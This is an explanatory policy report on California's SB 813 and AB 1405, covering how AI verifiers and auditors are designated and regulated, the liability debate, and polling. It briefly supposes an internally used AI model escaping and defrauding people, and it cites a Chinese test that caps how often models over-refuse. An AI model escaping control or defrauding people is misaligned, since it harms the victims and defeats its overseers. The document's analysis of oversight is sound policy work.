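By January 1, 2028, GovOps must decide what an applicant has to submit and how it will judge the application. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO and no minimum number of IVOs, whereas the March 2025 text required at least one.

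Suppose Alder, the invented nonprofit that assesses medical AI, wants to become an IVO. It would have to send GovOps four things:

- evidence of its qualifications
- enough information to show that it meets the published criteria
- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use
- any documents that GovOps needs to check the application

This is a lighter task than writing an MRO's ten-part plan.

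GovOps must write the criteria after considering existing standards from governments, standards organizations, auditors, AI companies and independent experts. At a minimum, it must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable ways to measure them, and whether the applicant has staff with enough technical expertise. It must also consider how the applicant manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the applicant as long as the payment does not depend on the result of the assessment.

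These criteria apply to the verifier, not to its clients' products. GovOps could find Alder fully qualified without deciding how often an insulin app may be wrong. Like the 2025 bill, the enacted law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. But an IVO's approval no longer protects anyone from a lawsuit, so a lenient IVO would do less damage than a lenient MRO could have.

GovOps must publish its criteria online, with a notice that publication is not a state endorsement of any AI system or model. It must also revise the criteria as law, technology and professional practice change. An IVO's designation has no expiration date, unlike an MRO's. The law does not specify whether an existing IVO must meet revised criteria, which will matter if testing methods change as quickly as AI systems do.

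### The working groups

GovOps must convene working groups to help it identify standards and write its criteria and procedures. The groups must include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors", which would prevent a single company from supplying all the industry engineers on a group. The law does not set the size of the groups or the balance between industry and other members.

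GovOps must also consult, as appropriate, a longer list of people and organizations, including universities, startups, companies that use AI, consumer and labor groups, and other government agencies.

The working groups are all that remains of the commission's role in setting standards. They can recommend existing standards to GovOps but cannot adopt any, and the law does not guarantee that a standard will exist for every kind of AI system. GovOps must report the groups' findings to the Legislature, but the law sets no deadline specific to that report.

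### Suspension and termination

GovOps must also develop procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. The procedures have to cover six matters:

1. failure to follow appropriate standards
2. material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures
3. conflicts of interest that impair its independence
4. inadequate documentation
5. conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question
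6. lapses in cybersecurity

The June version already included the first five as reasons for acting against any registered auditor. The sixth is newer and makes sense for organizations that may hold a developer's most sensitive information.

Several of these grounds are easier to meet than those in the March 2025 bill. GovOps might be able to act on a single failure to follow a standard, without showing a pattern. Careless work could also count, as conduct that raises doubts about an IVO's competence. GovOps can also suspend an IVO instead of ending its designation.

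But the list omits significant harm from a product, which was one of the March 2025 grounds. If an app that Alder had assessed gave a patient a fatal overdose, GovOps would have to look for a fault in Alder's work or conduct. That is probably fairer to Alder, because under the enacted law it assesses a product without vouching for it.

The law requires GovOps to consider the six matters but does not specify how serious a problem must be before an IVO loses its designation, or whether the IVO gets a hearing first. Both points still depend on the procedures.

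### The annual report and redactions

Each IVO must report to GovOps and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods, describe any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, and update the information in its application.

Unlike an MRO's report, an IVO's report does not have to include its findings. Alder could comply without disclosing that it had audited Tally, how many other apps it had examined, or how many had serious faults. Legislators will therefore learn how IVOs work but will need other sources to find out whether AI systems in California are becoming safer.

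An IVO may redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In any published version, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require anyone to publish the reports.

### What the law does not do

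The law's final section keeps audits voluntary. It also provides that no one becomes liable solely for not complying with a standard under the law, and that the state does not endorse any AI system or model.

A fourth limit is harder to interpret. Under the final section, an IVO does not have to audit compliance with state law "in order to register with the agency". Yet the law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, which concern compliance with state law. Read literally, the definition requires the work that the final section makes optional. The word "register" is also unclear. It could refer to the registry in AB 1405 or be left over from the August 24 draft, which used the phrase "registered IVO".

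The likely purpose is to let organizations qualify because they are good at measuring risk, even if they never check legal compliance. A laboratory that tests whether AI models can help people make biological weapons would be an obvious candidate. GovOps could settle this in its application requirements.

The law also gives IVOs no exclusive powers. Even the rule on evidence in lawsuits depends on which standard an audit followed, not on who carried it out. If Marlow hired an ordinary auditor who used a standard identified under the law, a court could consider that audit just as it could consider an IVO's. Designation gives an IVO the state's recognition of its expertise, which may help it attract clients and may persuade other governments to rely on its work.

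### The auditor registry in AB 1405

AB 1405 also took two years to pass. In August 2025, GovOps estimated that an earlier version would cost the agency $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The committee held the bill on August 29, as LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records, and Bauer-Kahan revived it in 2026. The earlier version would have opened a register of auditors by January 1, 2027, but the enacted version, Chapter 178, postponed this to 2029.

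CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has the final text, which bars unregistered auditors from conducting, offering or selling covered AI audits. To register, an auditor must pay an annual fee and give GovOps its contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any professional certifications, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It must also submit its operating procedure, including the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. GovOps will publish this information and give the auditor a registration number to display in its advertising.

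AB 1405 regulates how registered auditors behave, but it does not require GovOps to test their competence before registering them. Auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist, assign people who know enough about the subject, and obey independence rules, including a ban on auditing their own work. They must keep records for ten years and may not punish employees for reporting the auditor's violations to the state. GovOps must set up an online system for the public to report misconduct.

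An auditor must give its client a signed report on each audit. If Alder audited Marlow's controls, its report would have to set out the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence. It would also have to cover whether Marlow had followed its own safety procedures and, where appropriate, how it could fix any deficiencies. Alder would have to disclose the audit's limitations, such as records it had asked for and not received. This disclosure is valuable because a clean result means little if the auditor saw only part of the system. AB 1405 does not require either company to publish the report or send it to the state.

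If an auditor breaks these rules, GovOps can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, GovOps has to give it written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards. If GovOps finds that one of them has violated the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates.

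GovOps must begin issuing registration numbers on January 1, 2029, the same day that unregistered auditors have to stop work. Unless it opens the registry early, auditors will have no time to register before the ban begins. AB 1405 does protect against delay or disruption to audits that other laws already require.

It is also unclear whether the ban applies to a company's own staff. AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system for a third party, but the ban covers any "person", and the definition of a covered AI audit does not mention third parties. Read literally, the law could bar Marlow's employees from auditing Marlow's compliance. Its rules about clients and fees suggest that the Legislature was thinking of outside auditors. GovOps could clear this up through regulations, which AB 1405 allows it to adopt.

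### How the two laws fit together

GovOps runs both schemes, and both laws define a covered AI audit in the same way. Auditors must register under AB 1405 to carry out covered audits. Registration shows that they have disclosed their methods and are subject to rules of conduct. Designation under SB 813 is always optional, and it shows that GovOps has examined an auditor's expertise in assessing risk.

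For example, Marlow might hire Alder in 2030 to check whether its controls comply with a California law on medical software. Alder would have to be on the registry, whether or not it was also an IVO. If Marlow only wanted to know how often Tally suggests a dangerous dose, and no state law required controls on that, the work would probably not be a covered audit, so Alder could do it without registering. Alder's designation as an IVO would then be the only sign to hospitals that the state had looked at its qualifications.

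The schemes will also start at different times. GovOps could designate IVOs in 2028, before the registry exists, and those that conduct covered audits would have to register by the start of 2029. Neither law registers a designated IVO automatically or exempts it from the registration paperwork. However, SB 813 directs GovOps to avoid duplicate requirements where practicable, so the agency could accept the same documents for designation and registration.

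Audits are voluntary under both laws, so demand for them will depend on other legislation. SB 1119, another bill that Lehane endorsed, would require independent audits of companion chatbots. A law like that would give registered auditors steady work.

### After the signing

GovOps had no duties under SB 813 in the fall of 2026 because the law was not yet in effect. The governor's announcements that fall concerned a broader effort. On September 18, nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On November 18, he announced the next steps toward "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

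Mandatory standards could make SB 813 and AB 1405 more important than they look on their own. If California's agencies require AI developers to have particular safeguards, auditors will have more to check, even if companies can still choose whether to hire one.

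## The supporters' case for licensed private verifiers

The idea behind SB 813 is older than the bill and its sponsor. Gillian Hadfield described a general system of licensed private regulators in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*. She and Jack Clark applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and later expanded the argument in *Regulatory Markets*. Dean Ball adapted the idea for developers of the most advanced AI in April 2025, while he was a fellow at Fathom.

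### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark saw two weaknesses in how governments were regulating AI. One was a "technical deficit", a lack of usable technical rules. A law may require an AI system to be fair or robust without specifying what the system has to do to pass. Canada's rules for soft toys, by contrast, are so specific that any manufacturer can check a doll against them. A doll fails if a sample of its fabric, held at a 45-degree angle, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame travels five inches in seven seconds or less. There is no agreed equivalent for testing whether a hiring program is fair. Statisticians measure fairness in several ways, and no program can satisfy all of them at once.

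Governments have mostly hoped that industry standards bodies would work out the details. Hadfield and Clark called this a "democratic deficit" because it leaves political choices to engineers, most of whom work for the companies that will use the standards. Private experts could safely write standards for steamboat boilers in the 1830s because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what counts as discrimination by a hiring program.

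In a regulatory market, the government would set the required results and private regulators would decide how to achieve them. For self-driving cars, a regulator might analyze data from its clients' vehicles to spot dangerous driving. The government would track accident rates and could suspend the regulator's license if those vehicles crashed too often. Car companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, but they could choose among several. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than safety, since the government would hold them all to the same results.

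This only works if the government can measure the results, because otherwise a regulator can win clients by being lenient. Crashes are common enough to count, but some of the worst risks from AI are not. *Regulatory Markets* gives the example of biological weapons, where AI developers would have to hire licensed firms to test whether their models could help people make them. A government panel of experts would judge whether each firm's testing justified "high confidence" in the models that passed, since there would be no attack rate to check. The panel would need much of the expertise that governments are short of. Hadfield and Clark accepted that their system would reduce this problem but not remove it.

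They also warned that the system would fail if governments neglected to supervise the private regulators. They cited the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Federal Aviation Administration's underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

### Who is behind Fathom

Andrew Freedman, who gave the podcast interview with Hadfield, is a co-founder and the chief strategy officer of Fathom. The organization has described its founders as "a small group of policy and technical experts". Fathom describes itself as funded by philanthropists, whom the description does not name, and says it does not accept donations from corporations, including AI companies. The policy does not mention individual donors who own shares in AI companies, so it rules out only the most direct kind of industry funding.

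Fathom says the MRO model, which it later renamed the IVO model, came out of discussions at its 2025 Ashby Workshops. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* also credits academic research and conversations with hundreds of people from government, universities, industry and civil society. Hadfield and Clark's work already contained the main parts of the model, including government licenses and competition among private experts. The important change was that developers could choose whether to take part. By 2026, Fathom had partly reversed this change, arguing that some verification should be mandatory.

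### Why supporters prefer private verifiers

Fathom argues first that AI develops faster than governments can oversee it, so a law that goes into technical detail may soon be out of date. Ball's paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of several laws and bills that identified the most advanced models by the computing power used to train them. Developers then found they could make models much better at reasoning with extra training after the main run. Many of the computing thresholds would have missed these new models, even though they were plainly among the most advanced.

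A private verifier could have changed its tests without waiting for the Legislature, as could a government agency with the power to update its own rules. Speed is therefore a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but supporters need a further argument for having private organizations work them out.

Fathom argues that AI is too complex for most government regulators. Hadfield and Clark argue that even if governments could hire top engineers, those engineers would have little incentive or money to invent new ways of regulating AI. Private regulators could attract investors by selling their services.

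Ball worried less about hiring, noting that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, recruited capable staff. He was more concerned that agencies adopt new technology slowly and that legislatures underfund them. His example was the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export restrictions on AI chips. It had outdated computer systems and too little money, despite bipartisan support for its work. He thought philanthropists would gladly pay for private oversight of AI.

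China is a partial counterexample, since it shows that governments can write detailed tests for AI fairly quickly. *Regulatory Markets* describes how a Chinese government standards committee turned a 2023 regulation on generative AI into numerical tests. A model has to refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. It is less clear whether the tests are good, and Hadfield and Clark noted that the tests' effect on the quality and cost of AI systems was unknown.

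Ball also objected to a single AI regulator on political grounds. Lawyers, health care companies, media companies and others whose work AI threatens could lobby it, perhaps for a rule that a licensed professional must check everything an AI system produces in their field. He thought competition among private bodies would make such lobbying harder and stop requirements from steadily growing.

Hadfield and Clark warned that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they cannot support several competing regulators. This is a problem for Ball's proposal, which focuses on the few companies at the frontier. SB 813 would have had less trouble because it was also open to makers of ordinary applications, such as the hypothetical insulin app Tally.

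The last part of the argument is about what companies get in return. Hadfield and Clark would have forced them to buy regulatory services, but a voluntary scheme has to attract them. Fathom offered a competitive advantage and "legal certainty", which it said would also help prevent a "tort nightmare" as courts struggled to decide who was responsible for harm from AI. (A tort is a wrongful act, such as negligence, that lets the injured person sue.)

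Some evidence suggests that a competitive advantage is not enough by itself. In February 2026, Fathom held a workshop on IVOs at an AI safety conference in Paris. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that panelists there said industry demand for independent assessments was still too weak and venture capital firms were hesitant to invest. They mainly blamed a lack of visibility, which better marketing might fix. But a month earlier, McNerney had removed the voluntary model's strongest incentive, the presumption of reasonable care, from SB 813, so California was about to test the model without it.

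### Ball's proposal

Ball proposed that a legislature create a commission to license private governance bodies. A state commission might include the attorney general, the heads of public research universities, and people chosen by the governor and legislature. It would check whether each applicant was technically able to do the work and independent of the industry, but would not have broad power to write its own rules. The commission proposed for SB 813 in 2026, and later abandoned, was closer to this model than the Attorney General's role in the 2025 versions.

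Each private body would publish technical standards for safety and security. Joining one would be voluntary for developers, and the body would audit its members once a year. Ball wanted to certify the whole company, including its research practices and internal models, because developers update their models almost weekly. But in April 2025, McNerney agreed that certificates under SB 813 would cover specific models and applications.

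A certified company would have a safe harbor from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. If a criminal used a chatbot to write malicious software that shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the chatbot's certified developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body that certified it withdrew its certificate.

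Ball saw that developers might all choose the most lenient private body. He proposed that if a body's poor supervision of one company led to a major harm, the commission could revoke the body's license, and every company it had certified would lose its protection. Companies would then have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

The threat of revocation might be less effective than it sounds. Shutting down a private body that had certified most of the industry would be very disruptive, so the commission might hesitate. Ball himself called revocation a "blunt instrument" for serious misconduct. SB 813's March 2025 text made the threat weaker still, since it left unclear whether certificates would survive if an MRO lost its designation.

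### Ball's case against relying on lawsuits

Ball thought that without a scheme like this, lawsuits would be America's main way of governing frontier AI development. He considered lawsuits useful for many AI harms because courts can respond to problems as they appear, but he objected to making developers pay when customers misuse their models.

His main argument is that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody expects it to pay for crimes its customers commit with electricity. Likewise, the victims of a telephone scam cannot sue the phone company.

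Ball argues that AI is even harder for the courts because negligence liability depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and intelligence is useful for almost anything, so almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. He imagined a world in which people have the minds of apes until someone finds a spring whose water makes them intelligent and starts selling it. If the seller were liable for everything people did with their intelligence, nobody would stay in that business for long.

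One weakness of the comparison with telephones is that a phone company mostly carries whatever its customers say, while an AI developer trains its model and can make it refuse some requests. Ball himself wrote that developers could often prevent large-scale fraud more efficiently than the police could deal with it afterward, and that any sound system must make developers bear some of the cost of such harms. He also noted that phone and power companies are heavily regulated. His argument therefore supports protecting AI developers only if the private standards are demanding enough to replace the lawsuits.

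Ball had several practical complaints about the courts as well:

- Most tort cases end in a settlement or dismissal, so they produce few precedents to guide anyone else.
- Only about half the money that defendants pay reaches the victims. The rest goes to lawyers and other costs.
- Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example was Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target, even if it had done little wrong.
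- Developers that let anyone download their models might always lose, since they could have kept tighter control by not releasing them.
- Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards for AI, based on whichever cases happened to reach them. Ball feared that one bad ruling could cost the United States months in its competition with China.

For comparison, he cited the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which delivers about 85% of its money to people with certain vaccine injuries. But neither Ball's proposal nor SB 813 included a compensation fund. In the hospital example, the hospital would have to bear its own losses if the criminal had no money.

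### How SB 813 went further than Ball

SB 813's March 2025 text protected developers from many more claims than Ball's proposal did. The difference is clearest with Marlow's app, Tally. If a nurse follows Tally's instructions and a patient gets too much insulin, the app has failed without being misused. Ball's safe harbor would not have applied, but the March text would have let Marlow use its certificate as a defense. Ball's argument against lawsuits over misuse does not justify that defense, because Marlow chose the app's purpose, could foresee a wrong dose and was in a good position to prevent one.

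Ball also wanted developers to stay liable for harm from their own use of a model. He thought a company should face a lawsuit if a model it was using internally escaped and defrauded people. The March text did not treat a developer's own use differently. If a certified model damaged someone's property in this way, its developer would have had a defense unless the developer had committed intentional misconduct.

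The bill also covered more companies than Ball's proposal, since it included any AI model or application deployed in California. Ball was writing about frontier software and thought existing law could handle self-driving cars and robots reasonably well.

The May 2025 version of SB 813 was closer to one of Ball's fallback options, in which legislators could replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption that applied to all tort claims. He thought some developers might then stay out of the system, but he expected it to survive. Another option would have kept full protection only for smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage, a limit SB 813 did not have.

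### The scholars' letter and Fathom's analogies

Fathom also published an *Open Letter* to California lawmakers in which scholars and researchers in AI, technology policy and governance call the bill's framework "a novel and promising approach" that could encourage innovation while reducing the risk of harm "to persons and property". Their support is good evidence that the idea deserved serious attention, but weaker evidence that the scheme would have worked, since a novel approach has no track record.

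Fathom has compared its model to three existing systems, none of which is a close match.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a private organization that writes the accounting rules for American companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, recognizes those rules and requires public companies to follow them. This shows that a government can rely on private experts for technical rules. But FASB has no competitors, and it leaves the checking of accounts to separate audit firms, whereas an MRO would have written its own requirements and also decided who met them. Industry also has some influence on FASB. *Regulatory Markets* cites research that found industry groups supply 60% to 65% of the responses to FASB's consultations.

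The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guides to managing risks from AI and cyberattacks that, like SB 813, are voluntary and easy to revise. But NIST is a federal agency, which makes it an odd example for people who doubt that governments can keep up with technology. It also doesn't certify that companies have followed its guides. A better comparison may be a 2018 Ohio law that gives businesses an affirmative defense in data breach lawsuits if their security programs reasonably conform to NIST's cybersecurity framework or a similar one. That law is a precedent for rewarding good practice with legal protection, but it covers only one kind of harm, and the business has to prove in court that its program was good enough. Under SB 813's March text, the certificate would have replaced that proof.

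The nonprofit US Green Building Council runs LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings. Developers pay for a rating because tenants and buyers value it, and because some cities offer tax breaks or other benefits. LEED is the best match for the enacted law, under which a company might hire an IVO to impress its customers. However, a LEED rating does not protect a builder from a lawsuit if the roof collapses, and compulsory building codes already cover basic safety. LEED's success suggests that a private label can spread without a liability shield, which weakens the case for including one in SB 813.

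### Fathom's polls

Fathom has used opinion polls to argue that the public wants independent experts to oversee AI. Its *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports on a national survey of 2,036 people, conducted from August 28 to September 4, 2025, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Fathom also held four online focus groups with voters in California and Ohio.

Fathom asked people how far they trusted various groups to make sure that AI has proper guardrails. It found that 56% trusted independent experts a lot or somewhat, only slightly more than the 50% who said the same of technology companies. The figures were 44% for state agencies and 42% for federal agencies. The report's summary gives 35% for the federal government, which makes the gap look larger, but the detailed results show that this figure was for elected officials in Washington.

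The wording probably helped the experts too, because it described them as "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest". That sounds more appealing than an organization that AI companies pay to assess their products, which is how an IVO could work.

Fathom's most direct evidence for its model is a survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the IVO framework and 17% had a negative one. Few people could have had an opinion about IVOs before the pollster described them, so the result depends heavily on the description. Fathom's announcement of the result does not include that description, but it calls an IVO "independent" and "expert-led" and does not mention a liability shield. If respondents read something similar, the result is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted SB 813's original terms.

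In 2026, Fathom tried to test people's views more rigorously. Forbes Tate Partners surveyed another 2,036 people online from January 29 to February 4, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then rated principles paired with a drawback, and finally chose between competing positions. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 86% considered verification important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% considered accountability important "even if this creates liability risks for companies".

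These questions are better than ones that mention no downsides, but the downsides were vague and mostly affected other people. The questions didn't specify how much innovation would slow or what respondents might lose as a result. When respondents had to choose, the majorities often shrank. For example, 49% favored coordinating with other countries on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), while 41% favored keeping it fully under US control.

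The finding that 87% of people want companies to be accountable, even at the risk of lawsuits, also fits poorly with the original bill's plan to protect certified companies from lawsuits.

Trust in independent experts rose to 71% in the 2026 survey, and Fathom described the rise as a strengthening trend. But trust in technology companies also rose, from 50% to 61%, and trust in federal agencies rose from 42% to 51%. Such large increases in five months may partly reflect changes in the questions or in who answered them.

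Surveys by other organizations support part of Fathom's case. Gallup found that majorities favored independent expert testing, but also favored government regulation of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Many Americans seem to want the government to do more even though they doubt its competence. Private verifiers could be part of a larger government role, but the polls do not show that people prefer them to a government regulator.

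Fathom had an interest in favorable results because it was sponsoring SB 813 and had told Senate staff in 2025 that it was likely to qualify as an MRO. Fathom's *New Poll*, a press release about the 2026 survey, linked the findings to verification bills that state lawmakers were considering. The findings are still consistent with other surveys showing that Americans want more oversight of AI. They are least reliable on whether people support Fathom's own model, because Fathom chose how to describe it.

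### Trying out a verifier

Fathom also ran a one-day exercise with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that develops tools for studying AI systems, in which participants acted out an IVO's verification process. Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes the participants as experts in subjects that included machine learning, cybersecurity, mental health, philosophy and tort law. They then discussed two cases: an AI system that writes code with security flaws, and one that produces material encouraging self-harm.

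These cases were well chosen because they call for different kinds of testing. A verifier can have a model write thousands of programs and scan them for known flaws. Encouragement of self-harm is harder to catch, since it may depend on who the user is and what came earlier in the conversation. Panelists at the Paris workshop raised the same difficulty, saying that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while some failures appear only after hundreds of exchanges.

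The Paris workshop included a second simulation, which covered licensing and a crisis. Exercises like these can reveal gaps in a plan, such as no one being assigned to warn the public when a certified product turns out to be dangerous. But the participants have no money at stake, while a real verifier might lose a client by failing that client's product. Only real assessments, followed by records of how the products performed, could show whether verification prevents injuries.

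## The case against the bill from consumer groups and from industry

Consumer groups and technology trade associations both opposed SB 813 in April 2025. The consumer groups thought the bill would excuse AI companies from paying for the harm they caused, and wanted the state to regulate those companies directly. The trade associations thought the bill was vague and wanted California to rely on existing standards bodies. Over the next 16 months, amendments that satisfied one side sometimes gave the other a new reason to object.

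### Why the threat of lawsuits matters

Consumer groups mainly argue that a company that may have to pay for injuries has a financial reason to prevent them, and that a liability shield weakens or removes that reason.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff developed this argument most fully. They called independent assessment "a strong policy aim" and suggested that the trust a certificate earns from customers might be enough of a reward. But they thought a developer with immunity would have little economic reason to keep looking for new risks or to do more than its MRO required. They thought SB 813 would therefore set a maximum standard for AI safety, rather than the minimum that SB 1047 would have set.

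The March 2025 text would also have extended the defense beyond developers to anyone sued over harm from a certified product, including a company that had merely bought it. In the staff's example, a company buys certified self-driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the fleet company or the developer without proving intentional misconduct, which the staff called "an extremely high bar".

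The staff added that companies using certified products would have a reason not to examine those products' dangers, because knowing about them could make later harm look intentional. This is one of their best points, since the people who use a product often find faults that its makers missed. With Tally, the invented insulin app, hospital nurses would probably notice first that some doses were too high.

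In a joint letter, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger airplane. If an MRO had certified the AI system, its developer would have a defense as long as it did not mean to shoot down the plane. The defense would apply even if the Attorney General had already taken steps to remove the MRO's designation.

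The example is far-fetched, partly because an MRO would first have had to certify the software in a weapon. But the groups read the March text correctly, since it had no exception for recklessness and no limit on the size of the harm.

The committee's staff objected that immunity makes injured people absorb losses "for which they are not responsible". Consumer Attorneys of California argued that people should not lose their rights because an MRO had set poor standards, and that courts could already give a company credit for following good ones. The group's members earn fees from injury lawsuits, so it had a financial interest in preserving those lawsuits, just as Fathom had an interest in a scheme that might designate it as an MRO.

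### An invented example of a precaution

Suppose that Tally suggests doses that are too high for patients with kidney disease, causing two serious overdoses a year, each of which does $500,000 worth of harm. Marlow, the company that makes Tally, could prevent both by having the app check every patient's kidney tests, at a cost of $200,000 a year. On these invented figures, the check is plainly worthwhile, since it prevents $1 million in harm for a fifth of that amount.

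Suppose also that half the victims sue Marlow and recover their full losses. The others never learn that Tally was at fault, or decide not to sue. The yearly costs would then be:

| | Marlow adds the check | Marlow skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Marlow's cost under ordinary liability** | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| **Marlow's cost with a full shield** | $200,000 | $0 |
| **Patients' unpaid losses under ordinary liability** | $0 | $500,000 |
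| **Patients' unpaid losses with a full shield** | $0 | $1 million |

Under ordinary liability, Marlow saves $300,000 a year by adding the check. With a full shield, it saves $200,000 by leaving the check out, and the patients bear the entire loss.

A weaker shield might not change Marlow's decision. The check costs a fifth of the harm it prevents, so it saves Marlow money as long as victims recover more than a fifth of their losses. If a rebuttable presumption reduced their recovery from 50% to 30%, Marlow would still expect to pay $300,000 a year without the check, so it would add the check. If the presumption reduced their recovery to 10%, Marlow would expect to pay only $100,000 a year and would skip the check.

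Supporters thought a legal shield could make companies more careful. The March bill's findings, which CalMatters reproduces, described legal protection as a way to promote "heightened care" and start "a race to the top". In the example, Marlow's verifier, Alder, could refuse to certify Tally without the kidney check. Marlow would then have to add the check or face $500,000 a year in lawsuits.

A demanding MRO might even prevent more harm than the courts. If the check cost $700,000 a year, Marlow would not add it just to avoid $500,000 in lawsuits, even though the check would prevent $1 million in harm. Alder could still require the check for certification. Marlow would have a reason to agree if the certificate also protected it from more than $200,000 a year in lawsuits over Tally's other faults.

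This reply works best for dangers that the MRO already knows about. Marlow gets complaints from hospitals and can see how Tally behaves every day, so it would probably be the first able to discover the kidney problem. With a full shield, it would have little financial reason to investigate until Alder asked. The bill expected developers to tell their MROs about the risks they found, but Marlow would have nothing to report if it did not investigate.

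How much this matters depends on how strongly AI companies respond to the threat of lawsuits. Neither the staff's analysis nor the bill's findings included any measurements of that response.

### Handing public power to private bodies

CITED and its allies also objected that the bill would "privatize government regulatory authority". Hadfield and Clark had made a similar complaint about industry standards bodies, which they thought left political choices to engineers. If a state agency set a limit on how often an insulin app may suggest a wrong dose, it would normally have to publish a draft, take public comments and defend the rule in court if challenged. Under the March text, Alder could have set its own limit, and patients would have had no right to comment.

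The groups wanted "much more clear and enforceable definitions and directives" before the Legislature delegated such decisions to private entities. They also doubted whether any organization except Fathom could meet the bill's qualifications. If they were right, the state would have given this authority to the bill's sponsor.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, liked the bill's voluntary approach but also worried about private bodies gaining coercive power.

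Supporters replied that the state would stay in charge. In the open letter Fathom published, the scholars wrote that independent experts would write the standards "while still being accountable to government leaders". The Attorney General would choose the MROs and could revoke their designations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office also stressed that the standards would be voluntary, so an MRO could not impose anything on a developer that did not participate.

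The fact that participation was voluntary is a better answer to the Reason Foundation than to the consumer groups, because a developer could have decided whether to deal with an MRO, but a patient or pedestrian whose lawsuit failed because of a certificate would have had no choice.

CITED and its allies asked McNerney to remove the shield. They said there were other ways to encourage developers to accept regulation, but they preferred that the law require it, as it does for other products that can cause substantial harm.

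### What industry disliked in 2025

AI companies had the most to gain from the shield, yet several of their trade associations opposed the bill. The Judiciary Committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet objecting to other parts of the scheme. Chamber of Progress was also listed as an opponent, but the committee did not give the group's reasons.

The California Chamber of Commerce's main complaint was that companies could not tell what the bill required. It asked what would count as "heightened care" or a "significant harm", and what an incident report had to contain. These gaps would have mattered to a company deciding whether a certificate was worth the expense. Marlow might have spent a year meeting Alder's requirements, only for Alder to lose its designation because the Attorney General decided that another company's certified product had caused a significant harm,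 a risk Marlow could not have estimated.

The consumer groups also disliked the bill's vague language, but their fear was that it would let weak MROs keep their designations.

The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet thought MROs would include too few people from industry. TechNet warned that "overly academic" approaches might focus on what companies disclose to the public and neglect how they test products internally. The concern is serious because many of the people who know how to test advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them. But the March text did not stop an MRO from hiring such people. In January 2026, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described IVOs as groups of industry experts, academics and government officials.

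TechNet proposed building on the work of established standards bodies instead. It named the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards in the United States. According to TechNet, the California Air Resources Board and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had worked successfully through such bodies.

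An international standard would help a company that sells the same product in many places, since the company could design the product once. But writing a standard and checking whether a company has met it are separate jobs, and SB 813 was partly about who should do the checking. An MRO could have based its certificates on an ISO standard.

The supporters' argument about speed also applies to standards bodies. In a later letter, the California Chamber of Commerce itself said that standards bodies bring together thousands of experts "over many years".

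### How the amendments changed the argument

The amendments of May 1, 2025 mostly helped the consumer side. The new presumption of reasonable care protected only developers, so the fleet company in the staff's example would have lost its protection. The pedestrian's family could also have tried to rebut the presumption with evidence that the developer had skipped important tests. The amendments also required conflict-of-interest rules that would make MROs report on their directors, donors and income from certification.

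Industry got less from the amendments. They settled what a certificate would cover, but the California Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the May version still used "heightened care" and "significant harm" without defining them. The Attorney General would also continue to choose the MROs.

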